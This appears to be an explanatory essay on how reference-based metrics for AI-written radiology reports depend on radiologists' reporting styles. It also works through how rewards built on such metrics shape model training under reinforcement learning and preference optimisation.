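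The overlap between two human reviewers was 28.6% on the Nature-family papers and 35.3% on the ICLR papers. Between GPT-4 and a human reviewer, it was 30.9% and 39.2%. This comparison is fairer than the wound-care one because the humans and GPT-4 were each compared with one reviewer at a time. The researchers also limited the human reviewer's list to as many comments as GPT-4 had made. However, GPT-4 again helped to score its own work, this time by matching the comments.

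GPT-4's small lead doesn't seem to come from deeper criticism. On the Nature-family papers, it repeated 11.4% of the points that only one reviewer had made, 20.7% of those that two had made, and 31.7% of those that three or more had made, so it did best on the points most likely to appear in any review. On the ICLR papers, it was about a tenth as likely as humans to comment on novelty. Some researchers who received its feedback on their own papers found that it lacked an in-depth critique of their methods. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three more recent models with human reviewers on 300 submissions to ICLR 2026, and found many shared themes but systematic differences in emphasis.

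Two answers can overlap very little without either being wrong. *PRISM* (2026) describes a paper for which four human reviewers together listed 14 valid flaws and an LLM reviewer also listed 14, with almost none in common. This is a single case, but either list would have scored close to zero if the other had been the reference.

The overlap between human reviewers also changes over time. Gusev (2026) measured it somewhat differently in *Twice-Told Critiques*, dividing the number of shared problems by the length of the shorter list. Overlap between ICLR reviews rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Two reviews of the same paper overlapped more if a detector had flagged both as LLM-written or LLM-edited than if it had flagged neither. This doesn't prove that LLMs caused the rise, and overlap also grew between unflagged reviews. But if experts increasingly write with the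 same models, a score comparing their texts will partly measure how similar the models are. The percentage also depends on which model matches the problems. On one sample of papers, four matching models produced values between 10.9% and 14.8%, so it makes little sense to compare Gusev's percentages with Liang and colleagues'.

### Reading a model's score beside the experts' score

The expert-against-expert score is most informative when a model scores far below it. In 2002, the best of the three translation systems that Papineni and colleagues tested scored 0.093 on BLEU against two references, while two human translators scored 0.193 and 0.257. Human judges also rated the system's translations clearly worse. Without the human scores, a reader might have blamed the metric for the system's low score, since even good translations scored far below 1.

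The same figures show that an average over experts can hide a wide spread in their scores. One translator scored well above the other on BLEU, but judges who knew both languages found no significant difference between their translations. If a model scores between two such experts, its score can't show whether its work is better or worse than theirs.

GPT-4o scored higher than the experts in Yim and colleagues' experiment, although they treat the experts' score as an upper bound. They draw an analogy with labelling tasks, where disagreement between annotators limits how accurate any system can appear. A model can exceed the experts' score by being closer to each expert than the experts are to one another. Suppose that three clinicians all tell a patient to keep a wound clean and to see a doctor if it gets worse, and that each adds a different useful point. A metric that works like RadGraph-F1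 calculates the share of points in each text that match the other, then takes the harmonic mean of the two shares. Each clinician gets 0.67 against a colleague, because two of the three points in each answer match. A model that gives only the two common points gets 0.8, although its answer is less useful than any of the clinicians'.

A score above the experts' therefore means the output is more typical, by that metric, than an individual expert's text. To find out whether it is also better, researchers need assessments that don't use one expert's text as the standard, such as the blind checks against the X-ray in the Seoul and Mayo Clinic studies.

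## Why a valid report loses marks against a single reference

Suppose a chest X-ray is normal and a model writes: "The lungs are clear. Heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion." (A pleural effusion is fluid around a lung.) Two radiologists have also reported the X-ray. One listed the findings: "Lungs are clear. Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion." The other summarised them: "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality." The radiologists' reports are clinically equivalent and the model's report agrees with both, but its score depends on which one the test set uses as the reference.

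### Scoring one report against two references

If the BLEU-2 program ignores punctuation and capital letters, it finds 13 words in the model's report, of which 10 have a match in the itemised reference, and 12 pairs of neighbouring words, of which 8 have a match. BLEU-2 is the geometric mean of the two shares:

BLEU-2 = √(10/13 × 8/12) = 0.72

BLEU's penalty for outputs shorter than the reference doesn't apply here, because this output is longer than both references. The output shares only the word "no" with the summary reference. None of its word pairs match, so it scores 0 against that reference.

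The balanced form of ROUGE-L is twice the length of the longest series of words shared by two texts, divided by their combined length. The model's report shares a series of 10 words with the itemised reference, which gives 20 ÷ 23 = 0.87. It shares one word with the summary reference, which gives 2 ÷ 17 = 0.12.

RadGraph-F1 compares clinical terms and their labels, such as whether a finding is present or absent. The model's report and the itemised reference contain the same terms (lungs, clear, heart, size, normal, pleural, effusion), so the score should be 1 if the program labels them consistently. The summary reference contains "acute", "cardiothoracic" and "abnormality". None of these match the report's terms, so the score is 0, even though a doctor knows that "cardiothoracic" covers the heart and lungs.

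Against the itemised reference, the report has three matched findings and no errors, so its GREEN score is 3 ÷ (3 + 0) = 1. Against the summary, the score depends on whether GREEN's language model counts "no pleural effusion" as a match for "no acute cardiothoracic abnormality". Because the report contains no errors, a single match is enough for a score of 1, and without one the score is 0.

| Metric | Against the itemised reference | Against the summary reference |
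|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.72 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 1 | 0 |
| GREEN | 1 | 1 or 0 |

GREEN also gives normal findings the same credit as abnormal ones, so the marks a report loses for a mistake depend on how many normal findings the reference contains. Suppose a report omits one important abnormality. If it matches the reference on five normal findings, it scores 5 ÷ (5 + 1) = 0.83. If the reference condenses those five findings into one, the report scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 if the language model still counts a match, and 0 if it doesn't.

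Jeong and colleagues found a real case of this in IU X-ray, a public collection of chest X-rays and reports. A report by the model CheXagent omitted a stable granuloma (a small nodule of scar-like tissue, usually harmless) but correctly reported no pleural abnormalities. Its GREEN score was 0.833, which is consistent with five matches and one error. The researchers then condensed the normal findings in the reference, and radiologists confirmed that the new version was clinically equivalent to the original. The same report scored 0 against the new version because GREEN no longer counted any matches. Doctors may disagree about how much to penalise the missed granuloma, but the score shouldn't depend on how the reference words its normal findings.

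GREEN's training may have contributed to this. Ostmeier and colleagues made its training pairs by matching reports at random, matching each report with a very similar one, removing and shuffling sentences, altering individual findings, and having a model write a report from the image. They didn't design any of these methods to produce an equivalent report in another radiologist's style, so GREEN may have had few examples of a list and a summary that mean the same thing.

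### Changing the reference and keeping the output

To measure how often reporting practice affects a comparison between models, Jeong and colleagues rewrote the references in four data sets and scored the same outputs against the old and new versions. They first worked with a board-certified radiologist to sort the differences between equivalent reports into four dimensions covering eight reporting habits.

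| Dimension | Habit | Example of two equivalent versions |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Structure | Headings and numbered points, or continuous prose |
| Organisation | Section assignment | Possible diagnoses in both the findings and the impression, or only in the impression |
| Completeness | Findings scope | Every normal and abnormal finding, or only the key abnormalities |
| Granularity | Anatomical detail | A nodule in the "right upper lobe anterior segment", or in the right lung |
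| Granularity | Quantitative detail | "Cardiothoracic ratio of 0.55", or "mild cardiomegaly" |
| Language | Terminology | "Cardiomegaly", or "enlarged cardiac silhouette" |
| Language | Hedging | "Worrisome for", or "concerning for" |
| Language | Negation | "No pneumothorax. No pleural effusion", or "Pleural spaces are clear" |

The eight habits gave 12 kinds of rewriting because some habits could be changed in two directions, such as towards more or less anatomical detail. For quantitative detail, the researchers only replaced numbers with descriptions, because most references contain no measurements and adding them would have meant making them up.

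OpenAI's o3 model rewrote the references, acting as both generator and verifier. The generator received a reference and a target habit, and was told to change as little else as possible and add no new information. The verifier checked that the new version had the target habit and was clinically equivalent to the original. If the version failed, the generator tried again, up to five times. The verifier also flagged references that could not be rewritten or did not need to be, such as reports already in continuous prose.

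Thirteen board-certified radiologists then checked 480 pairs of original and rewritten reports, ten for each kind of rewriting in each data set. In one task, they rated how realistic individual reports were, and the rewritten report scored at least as high as the original in 92.7% of pairs. In the other, they compared the two reports directly and judged 89.4% of pairs equivalent. They found minor discrepancies that would not affect treatment in another 9.4%, and major discrepancies in the remaining six pairs.

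The instructions may have improved these results somewhat. The radiologists knew from them that the researchers intended the reports to be equivalent. They also saw a full list of findings paired with a list of only the key abnormalities as an example of equivalence, and this is one of the differences under test. Even with this guidance, the radiologists agreed unanimously on only 68.5% of pairs. But major discrepancies were so rare that they can hardly explain large changes in score.

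The radiologists read both the findings and the impression, but the metrics scored only the findings section. If a rewrite moves a diagnosis from the findings to the impression, the whole report stays equivalent, but the scored section loses information. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that this can exaggerate the effect of section assignment. The other kinds of rewriting mostly avoid the problem.

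### How far the scores moved

The researchers tested nine open-source models with nine metrics on 13,533 X-ray studies. Of these, 10,000 came from ReXGradient-160K, 2,882 from MIMIC-CXR, 590 from IU X-ray and 61 from CheXpert Plus.

Nine models and four data sets give 36 average scores per metric. For each kind of rewriting, Jeong and colleagues calculated how much each average changed. They divided each change by the standard deviation of that metric's 36 original averages to compare metrics with different scales. They then took the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the 36 changes. The table shows the mean and the largest of these ranges across the 12 kinds of rewriting.

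| Metric | Mean interquartile range | Largest interquartile range |
|---|---|---|
| CRIMSON | 0.083 | 0.345 |
| GREEN | 0.245 | 0.739 |
| RaTEScore | 0.384 | 1.443 |
| RadCliQ | 0.512 | 1.101 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 0.741 | 1.542 |

The interquartile range measures how unevenly a rewriting affects the scores. If a rewriting lowered all 36 averages by the same amount, the range would be 0 and no model would overtake another. A wide range means some averages changed much more than others. These differences can be between data sets or between models, but only differences between models can change the ranking on a given data set.

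Some RadCliQ averages also shifted by 1.5 to 2 standard deviations when the rewritten references had headings and numbered points. RadGraph-F1 shifted by similar amounts when the references had more anatomical detail.

The two LLM judges, CRIMSON and GREEN, had the lowest mean ranges in the table, probably because a language model can recognise many paraphrases that a comparison of terms misses. Jeong and colleagues used versions of both that run on small open models and warn that the results could differ with another language model.

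### Why CRIMSON is steadier

CRIMSON's mean range was about a third of GREEN's, although both use language models. *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) left normal findings out of the comparison because radiologists' styles of reporting them vary so much. In the example of the normal X-ray, neither the references nor the output contains an abnormality, so CRIMSON gives the output 1 against both references.

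For other X-rays, a language model lists the abnormal findings in each report and gives each one a weight according to its clinical importance:

- 1 for an urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the heart and lungs)
- 0.5 for a finding that needs action but is not urgent, such as a nodule
- 0.25 for a finding that needs no action but is worth recording, such as a cervical rib (an extra rib at the base of the neck)
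- 0 for a finding that is harmless or normal for the patient's age, such as a winding aorta in an older person

The score is then

CRIMSON = (credit for matched findings − weight of false findings) ÷ total weight of the reference's findings

A matched finding earns its full weight if the details are right. If an output reports a moderate effusion but puts it on the wrong side, the finding earns 0.25 instead of 0.5. Differences that don't matter for treatment, such as "small" instead of "tiny", don't lower the score. If false findings outweigh the credit, a second formula keeps the score above −1.

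CRIMSON would also have given the report with the missing granuloma the same score against both references. If the language model gave the granuloma a weight of 0.25, a report with no abnormal findings would score 0. If the weight were 0, it would score 1. The right score depends on how important the granuloma is, not on how the radiologist described the normal pleura.

But a radiologist can also leave out an abnormal finding, and CRIMSON doesn't always allow for that. Suppose an X-ray shows a moderate effusion and a cervical rib, and a model correctly reports both. If the reference mentions both, the output scores 1. If the radiologist left out the rib, CRIMSON counts the rib as a false finding, and the score falls to (0.5 − 0.25) ÷ 0.5 = 0.5. If the rib is the only abnormality and the reference doesn't mention it, the formula for negative scores gives −0.25 ÷ 1.25 = −0.2.

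This fits with Jeong and colleagues, who found that CRIMSON scores still changed noticeably when they reduced the references to key abnormalities or moved content between sections. The effect could be larger with references like the short emergency reports from Seoul, which often left out an enlarged heart.

The weights are also partly a matter of judgement. When the open version of CRIMSON and a radiologist found the same type of error, they rated its importance the same in 73.5% to 80.3% of cases, depending on the radiologist. Most differences were between neighbouring levels. But in the lone cervical rib example, lowering the weight from 0.25 to 0 changes the score from −0.2 to 1.

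Baharoon and colleagues also tested nine metrics on 30 small ranking problems, for which three cardiothoracic radiologists set the right order. CRIMSON solved all 30 and GREEN solved 10. Of the three problems about normal findings, CRIMSON solved all, CheXbert two, and the other seven metrics none. However, the same team designed CRIMSON and the problems, which reflect the metric's principles. The results of Jeong and colleagues are stronger evidence that CRIMSON is less sensitive to reporting practice, because a different team chose the rewritings.

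### When another model comes out on top

Jeong and colleagues studied nine chest X-ray models, including Libra and CheXOne. When RadCliQ scored the models' MIMIC-CXR reports against the original references, Libra ranked first and CheXOne third. When the researchers condensed the normal findings in the references, CheXOne rose to first and Libra fell to second.

They repeated the comparison with all 12 kinds of rewriting, calling a difference significant if its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Libra had been significantly better with the original references, but it remained so with only two kinds of rewriting, one of which turned the references into continuous prose. Four kinds produced no significant difference, and with the other six, CheXOne was significantly better. When a kind of rewriting couldn't be applied to a reference, the researchers kept the original score, so these results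 include many cases in which nothing changed.

Rewording the references can reverse a ranking because models also differ in their usual wording. On ReXGradient-160K, MedVersa uses the word "cardiomediastinal", which covers the heart and the space between the lungs, in 59.6% of its reports. MedGemma-4B usually describes the parts separately and uses the word in 0.7%. One type of rewording changed phrases in the references such as "heart size and mediastinal contours" to "cardiomediastinal silhouette". In the cases where this was possible, MedVersa's RadCliQ result improved by 0.07 and MedGemma-4B's got worse by 0.13, although both models' reports were unchanged.

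Most comparisons between models gave the same result after the rewritings. Each metric allows 144 comparisons, because nine models form 36 pairs on each of four data sets. Jeong and colleagues counted how often a rewriting both reversed the order of two models and changed the statistical conclusion, for example from a significant lead to a tie. For the median kind of rewriting, this happened in 7.6% of comparisons with RadGraph-F1, 7.0% (about 10 of the 144) with RadCliQ and 4.7% with RaTEScore. It rarely happened with CRIMSON and CheXbert-F1. CheXbert-F1 may have been stable because the researchers used it to compare only five diseases, which leaves out most of the detail in a report.

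Radiologists probably differ in several reporting habits at once. One who omits normal findings may also give less anatomical detail. When Jeong and colleagues combined such rewritings, they generally found more reversals. Even CRIMSON reversed the order in 6.2% of comparisons when the references had both fewer findings and less anatomical detail, although many of these reversals may have been between models with nearly equal scores.

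Jeong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test models against references in the local style, since following that style can be part of a report's quality. This is sensible for a hospital choosing a product. But readers of a public leaderboard are likely to interpret a higher score as better medicine, and they can't tell from the score alone how much of it comes from style.

### Reports from six hospitals

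*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) had already tested the effect of style, using 40 reports each from hospitals in Australia, Germany, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and the United States. The Taiwanese reports were full of abbreviations, while the American ones were longer than average and often had subsections. The German reports were machine translations, with odd phrases such as "gastric tube subphrenically blanked out".

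GPT-4 rewrote each report in the style of MIMIC-CXR, and a clinical expert checked ten of the rewrites. GPT-4 then added a few errors to each rewritten report to imitate an imperfect model. Banerjee and colleagues used seven metrics to score these flawed reports against both the original references and the rewritten ones.

Six of the seven metrics gave significantly better scores with the rewritten references at every hospital. For the Australian reports, average BLEU-2 rose from 0.23 to 0.70 and RadGraph-F1 from 0.41 to 0.65. The seventh metric, a version of FineRadScore in which GPT-4 counts the lines of a report that need correction, showed no significant difference at any hospital. Its average count for the Australian reports was 4.15 lines with the original references and 3.92 with the rewritten ones.

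These increases exaggerate what a change of style would do to a real model's score. GPT-4 made each flawed report directly from the rewritten reference and was told to keep most lines exactly the same, so the two texts shared whole sentences. A real model that had learned the style of MIMIC-CXR would still write its own sentences. The study by Jeong and colleagues is more realistic here because its outputs came from models that had seen the X-rays but not the references.

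The six hospitals' reports show how style can hide errors. In one Australian case, the reference was a single sentence about thickened airway walls that probably indicated bronchitis. A report with one error gave the same diagnosis but also stated that there were no other abnormalities, and it scored 0.09 on BLEU-2. Another report contained six errors, including a catheter on the wrong side and a collapsed lung that wasn't there, but it kept much of the reference's wording and scored 0.42.

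RadGraph-F1 had a similar problem with a Lebanese report. The reference described the heart's outline as "normal", while the flawed report described it as "within the acceptable range". The program extracted "within", "acceptable" and "range" as separate terms, none of which matched "normal". It also labelled the word "infiltrates" differently in the two reports, so even a shared term didn't count as a full match.

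An internal medicine physician and a radiology resident counted the errors in the flawed reports, and the researchers compared each metric's ranking of the reports with the experts' ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. With the original references, BLEU-2 had a negative correlation at all six hospitals, between −0.48 and −0.20, so it tended to favour the reports with more errors. FineRadScore's correlations were between 0.34 and 0.60, and they improved at five of the six hospitals with the rewritten references. Every other metric still had a negative correlation at one or more hospitals. A common style therefore helped, but it didn't stop metrics from treating a mistake such as "left" for "right" as one mismatched word among many.

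### Why thousands of cases don't cancel it out

Because test sets contain thousands of cases, random differences in reporting practice cancel out. If one radiologist's wording happens to favour Libra and another's happens to favour CheXOne, the two effects offset each other in the average.

Suppose two models are equally good, and the wording of each reference shifts the gap between their scores by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 2,882 cases, the random differences almost average out, leaving the average gap with a standard error of 0.2 ÷ √2,882, or about 0.004.

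Suppose most of the references share a habit, such as listing every normal finding, that favours one model by an average of 0.02 per case. The expected gap is 0.02 however many cases there are. With 100 cases, the standard error is also 0.02, so the result would look inconclusive. With 2,882 cases, the same gap is about five times the standard error, so the favoured model would misleadingly appear to be clearly better.

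Confidence intervals don't reveal the problem either. Jeong and colleagues calculated theirs by repeatedly resampling the test cases, but each case kept the same reference. The intervals therefore show how much the result might change with other patients, not with other reporting habits. The comparison of Libra and CheXOne used averages over all 2,882 MIMIC-CXR studies, and the significant lead still switched from one model to the other.

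The rewritings are a severe test, because they push every suitable reference in the same direction. In a real hospital, some radiologists write lists and others write summaries, so part of the effect may cancel out when scores are averaged. Less of it will cancel if the radiologists have similar habits. The reports from six countries suggest that colleagues at one hospital can write quite alike, and all of MIMIC-CXR comes from one hospital. References from many hospitals would probably mix more styles, though they could still share national habits. Averaging also doesn't help when each score is used separately, as when a metric is used to choose the preferred output for a single training case.

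### A test in which the rankings held

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) found more reassuring results with MedHELM, a collection of 35 tests of language models on medical tasks, but noticed that some of their references were flawed. In one test, models had to write the impression of a radiology report from its findings section, but some of the reference impressions contained information from the patient's record that the models hadn't received.

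To see whether flawed references affected the results, Bedi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini flag them in five tests they had built from existing medical data. It flagged fewer than 5% of the references in three of the tests. In the other two, outputs received similar average scores whether or not their references were flagged. When the researchers left out the flagged references and recalculated the results, the models' rankings stayed the same.

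The researchers credit the way they scored free-text answers. Three language models acted as a jury and rated each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. For a note on a consultation, the jury received the conversation between doctor and patient as well as the reference, with instructions to judge the note by the conversation and compare it with the reference "when needed". A note could get high marks for a correct statement that the reference lacked, because the jury could find the statement in the conversation. Most metrics for X-ray reports compare the report only with the reference.

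It is less clear that the jury judges answers better than a reference-based metric. On a combined sample of 56 notes and medical answers, the jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 and ROUGE-L's was 0.36, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On the 31 consultation notes alone, ROUGE-L did better, at 0.45 to the jury's 0.31. The samples were too small to settle the question, since both confidence intervals for the notes ran from 0 to about 0.7.

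MedHELM's check also didn't vary reporting practice. GPT-4o-mini was told to flag references that used outside information, so a brief impression and a detailed one could both pass. The remaining references kept their original structure, level of detail and wording. The result suggests that a jury with access to the source can tolerate some faulty references, but Bedi and colleagues didn't test whether the rankings would also hold if clinicians with different reporting habits had written all the references.

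## What output a single-reference reward favours

A metric that is sensitive to reporting practice can rank the wrong model first when it is used to compare finished models. If its score is used as a reward, it also changes the reports a model writes, because training makes high-scoring text more probable. A short calculation shows which text scores high when experts differ.

### The average over possible references

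The reference for a case depends on which radiologist happened to be on duty. Let x be the case, r the reference, and p(r|x) the probability that a case like x has r as its reference. The model receives x but can't tell who wrote the reference, so it can't adapt its output y to that person's habits. If s(y, r) is the metric's score, the expected reward for y is

J(y) = sum over all r of p(r|x) × s(y, r)

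Each case has only one reference, so training doesn't calculate this sum. But a training set contains thousands of similar cases, such as normal X-rays, reported by radiologists with different habits. If the model writes the same kind of report for all of these cases, its average reward will be close to J(y). A model could score higher by memorising the reference for each training case, but that wouldn't help with new patients.

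The output with the highest J is the one most similar, on average, to what the experts write. Statisticians call it the minimum Bayes risk choice, where risk is expected loss and the loss here is 1 − s. Kumar and Byrne applied the idea to translation in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (2004). They credit the rule to a 1977 textbook by Bickel and Doksum and to work on speech recognition by Goel and Byrne (2000). Their system generated 1,000 candidate translations of each Chinese sentence and picked the one closest, on average, to the likely translations. Ideally, they would have used the probability of a human translator producing each translation, but they didn't have those probabilities and used their translation model's instead. A reference-based reward comes closer to the ideal because experts wrote the references.

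The best output also depends on the metric. If the metric rewards only exact matches, the best output is the most common text, as Kumar and Byrne show. Suppose that 30% of radiologists describe a normal X-ray as "No acute cardiothoracic abnormality" and the other 70% each write a different list. An exact-match reward favours the short sentence, but a reward for similarity may favour a typical list. Differences that the metric ignores don't affect the reward. For example, *SDR* (Gulluk, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that compares reports as unordered sets of sentences, so it doesn't favour any particular order.

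### An invented example with two styles

In a made-up example, 60% of experts write in style A and 40% in style B, and the two styles are clinically equivalent. Two texts have a similarity of 0.8 if they share a style and 0.3 if they don't. A blend of the two styles, which no expert writes, has a similarity of 0.65 to texts in style A and 0.60 to texts in style B.

| Output | Score if the reference is A | Score if the reference is B | Expected score J |
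|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Always B | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Always the blend | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Always using style A scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.60. A model that copied the experts perfectly, including how often they use each style, would score only 0.56, which is also what the experts score against each other in the example. A model can therefore outscore the experts just by dropping the less common style. Ordinary training on the references would ideally reproduce the 60/40 mix.

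The blend scores highest because it is fairly close to both styles. Something similar can happen with a real metric such as ROUGE-L. The two earlier reports on a normal X-ray were a list ("Lungs are clear. Heart size is normal. No pleural effusion.") and a summary ("No acute cardiothoracic abnormality."). If 60% of radiologists write exactly the list and 40% exactly the summary, the list has an expected ROUGE-L score of 0.66 and the summary 0.49. A report that gives the summary and then the list gets 0.68, although it says everything twice.

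Minimum Bayes risk, as Kumar and Byrne used it, can only choose from a list of candidates. The 2024 paper *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* describes the result as the medoid, the most central member of the list. If the candidates were the experts' own reports, the choice would be A. A trained model isn't limited to a list, but reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model produces. If the starting model never writes the blend, training is unlikely to produce it.

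### How far reinforcement learning moves the model

Now leave out the blend and start with a model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40%. If the only goal were a high expected score, the best model would always write A. To stop the model from changing too much, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward:

objective = expected score − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the known solution to this problem. The best model multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(J/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out when one probability is divided by the other, so

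new ratio of A to B = old ratio × exp((J(A) − J(B)) ÷ β)

The old ratio of A to B is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5, and the difference in expected score is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. With β = 0.05, the new ratio is 1.5 × exp(0.10 ÷ 0.05) = 1.5 × 7.39 = 11.1. The model therefore writes A in 11.1 ÷ 12.1 = 92% of cases and B in 8%.

A weaker penalty has a much larger effect, because the difference in score is in the exponent. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe β = 0.001 as common. They calculate that at this setting, a score difference of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring output 2.6 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other if both started out equally likely. They conclude that losing the less common outputs is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, rather than a failure of training. If A and B had the same expected score,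 the ideal solution would keep the 60/40 split at any value of β.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study how training reaches its solution rather than the solution itself. In their analysis, each output's update is proportional to its current probability, so the more common of two equally good outputs gets the larger update. This requires some worse outputs to be present, because their formula gives no change if every output earns the same reward. They argue that the KL penalty resists this effect without removing its cause. A starting model trained on a hospital's reports already favours the hospital's most common style, so this effect would add to the difference in expected score.

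Their remedy divides each reward by the output's current probability, so that the final probabilities are proportional to the rewards. In the example, the ratio of A to B would stay at about 55/45. The model would also keep producing poor reports, in proportion to their rewards.

### What preference pairs leave out

Training on preference pairs can push the model further towards style A. Suppose the model writes one report in each style for every case, and the metric marks the one closer to the reference as preferred. The style A report is preferred whenever the reference is in style A, which is 60% of the time.

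DPO trains the model on these pairs. It assumes that the probability of A being preferred depends on how much the ratio of A to B has grown since the start:

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × log(growth in the ratio)))

The best fit sets this probability to the 60% in the data, which requires β × log(growth) = log(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.405. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default, so log(growth) is 4.05 and the ratio is multiplied by exp(4.05), or about 58. The new ratio is 1.5 × 57.7 = 86.5, so the model writes A in about 99% of cases and B in 1%.

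The reinforcement learning example used a different β, but using the same value for both methods makes the contrast larger:

| β | A/B split after reinforcement learning | A/B split after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62/38 | 69/31 |
| 0.1 | 80/20 | 99/1 |
| 0.05 | 92/8 | 99.98/0.02 |

These are the results of ideal training. A real run can stop much earlier, so they show the direction of the change but not how far a particular model will move.

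Reinforcement learning and DPO give different results because a preference pair records which report scored higher but not by how much. Suppose the metric is barely sensitive to style, with a similarity of 0.80 within a style and 0.79 between styles. The difference in expected score shrinks from 0.10 to 0.002, and reinforcement learning with β = 0.05 ends at 61/39, almost where it started. A still wins 60% of the pairs, so DPO still ends at 99/1. Using even a slightly style-sensitive metric to label preference pairs can therefore change style a lot.

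Some forms of reinforcement learning also remove the size of the difference between scores. GRPO, which Gulluk and colleagues use, normally divides each score's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group. If a group contains only A and B, a gap of 0.01 between their scores then counts as much as a gap of 0.5.

Comparing outputs in pairs can also change which one is best. The blend had the highest expected score, but when it is included again, A wins the largest share of comparisons. A beats both the blend and B whenever the reference is in style A, which is 60% of the time. The blend wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 60% with B, an average of 50%, and B wins 40% against each of the others.

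Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study preference data that depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects the choice but isn't available to the model. In their work this is often the identity of the person comparing two answers, and here it is the identity of the radiologist who wrote the reference. They show that standard preference learning ranks outputs by how often they win against the alternatives on average, a voting rule known as the Borda count. If the hidden context affects every output's score in the same random way, the Borda count and the expected score give the same ranking. The example doesn't meet this condition, because changing the reference raises one style's score and lowers the other's. They also prove that no method given only the winner of each comparison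 can always recover the ranking by expected score, even with unlimited data.

### Correct findings that few radiologists mention

The styles so far have been clinically equivalent, but the same calculation applies if some radiologists mention a finding and others don't. Suppose an X-ray shows a small nodule, a report matches the reference on four other findings, and GREEN counts each mismatch as clinically significant. If the reference mentions the nodule, a report with it scores 1 on GREEN and a report without it scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. If the reference doesn't mention the nodule, the scores are reversed.

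If 30% of radiologists would mention the nodule, a report that includes it has an expected score of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. A report that leaves it out gets 0.94. Including it raises the expected score only if more than half of the radiologists would mention it.

CRIMSON's weights don't remove the problem. Suppose an effusion and a nodule each have a weight of 0.5, and every radiologist reports the effusion but only some report the nodule. A report with both findings scores 1 if the reference has both, and 0 if the reference has only the effusion. A report with only the effusion scores 0.5 if the reference has both, and 1 if the reference has only the effusion. If CRIMSON were the reward, mentioning the nodule would raise the expected reward only if more than two-thirds of radiologists would mention it.

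A doctor may want to know about a finding even when it is well below these thresholds. Overlooking a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan, but in the GREEN example a missing nodule and an extra one each lower the score by 0.2. Reports can mention a finding that rarely. The original reports in Seoul, for example, usually left out enlarged hearts. If those reports were the references, a reward like GREEN could teach a model to leave out a finding it could recognise.

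The reward can still favour reporting a rare disease. The probability p(r|x) concerns one particular X-ray, so if anyone who saw the image would report the disease, mentioning it raises the expected score. But the model has to be able to recognise the disease. Suppose it can't tell ten X-rays apart, and one of them shows a tension pneumothorax. Only one of the ten references mentions it, so the best output under GREEN is a report that leaves it out, even though a doctor would want a warning about a 10% chance of an emergency.

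A metric could penalise omissions more heavily, but preference pairs might undo this. Suppose a metric deducts 0.40 for a missing nodule and only 0.05 for an extra one, and 30% of references mention the nodule. A report that omits it loses an average of 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.12, while one that mentions it loses 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, so a reward based on the score favours mentioning it. But in the preference pairs, the report that omits the nodule scores higher 70% of the time, so DPO favours leaving it out.

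Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example, a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. A few users badly need this information, but preference learning trains the chatbot to omit it because every comparison counts the same, however strong the preference.

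### When the input reveals the author or hospital

The calculation assumed that the model can't tell who wrote the reference, but the input can give clues. The nine models that Jeong and colleagues tested received the sections on the reason for the examination, the comparison and the technique along with the images. A radiologist or department may have a typical way of filling in these sections. The images may contain clues too, such as a hospital's markers for left and right.

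If the input reveals the author's style, the model can match it and score 0.80 on every case in the example, compared with 0.63 for the blend. Training therefore rewards the model for using any usable clue to the style, even an uncertain one. In the example, the blend is best when the probability of a style A reference is between about 36% and 67%, while A is best above that range and B below it. If a phrase in the technique section usually comes from a hospital where 75% of radiologists write in style A, the phrase is enough to make A the better choice.

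A model trained on reports from two hospitals could therefore learn both house styles, which might suit those hospitals if they use the model themselves. But if only one hospital's radiologists mention healed rib fractures, the model could learn to mention or omit the same fracture depending on where the patient had the X-ray. At a third hospital, the clues it uses to choose a style might point to the wrong one or to neither. A test set from the original two hospitals wouldn't reveal this problem, because the clues would still work there.

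### When one uniform style is harmless

A reasonable objection is that a model doesn't need to write in several styles. Doctors who read many reports can find information faster if it is always in the same place. A model that switched between lists and summaries at random would annoy them, even if it used each style exactly as often as radiologists do. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a tuned model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe without repeating it in half of its answers.

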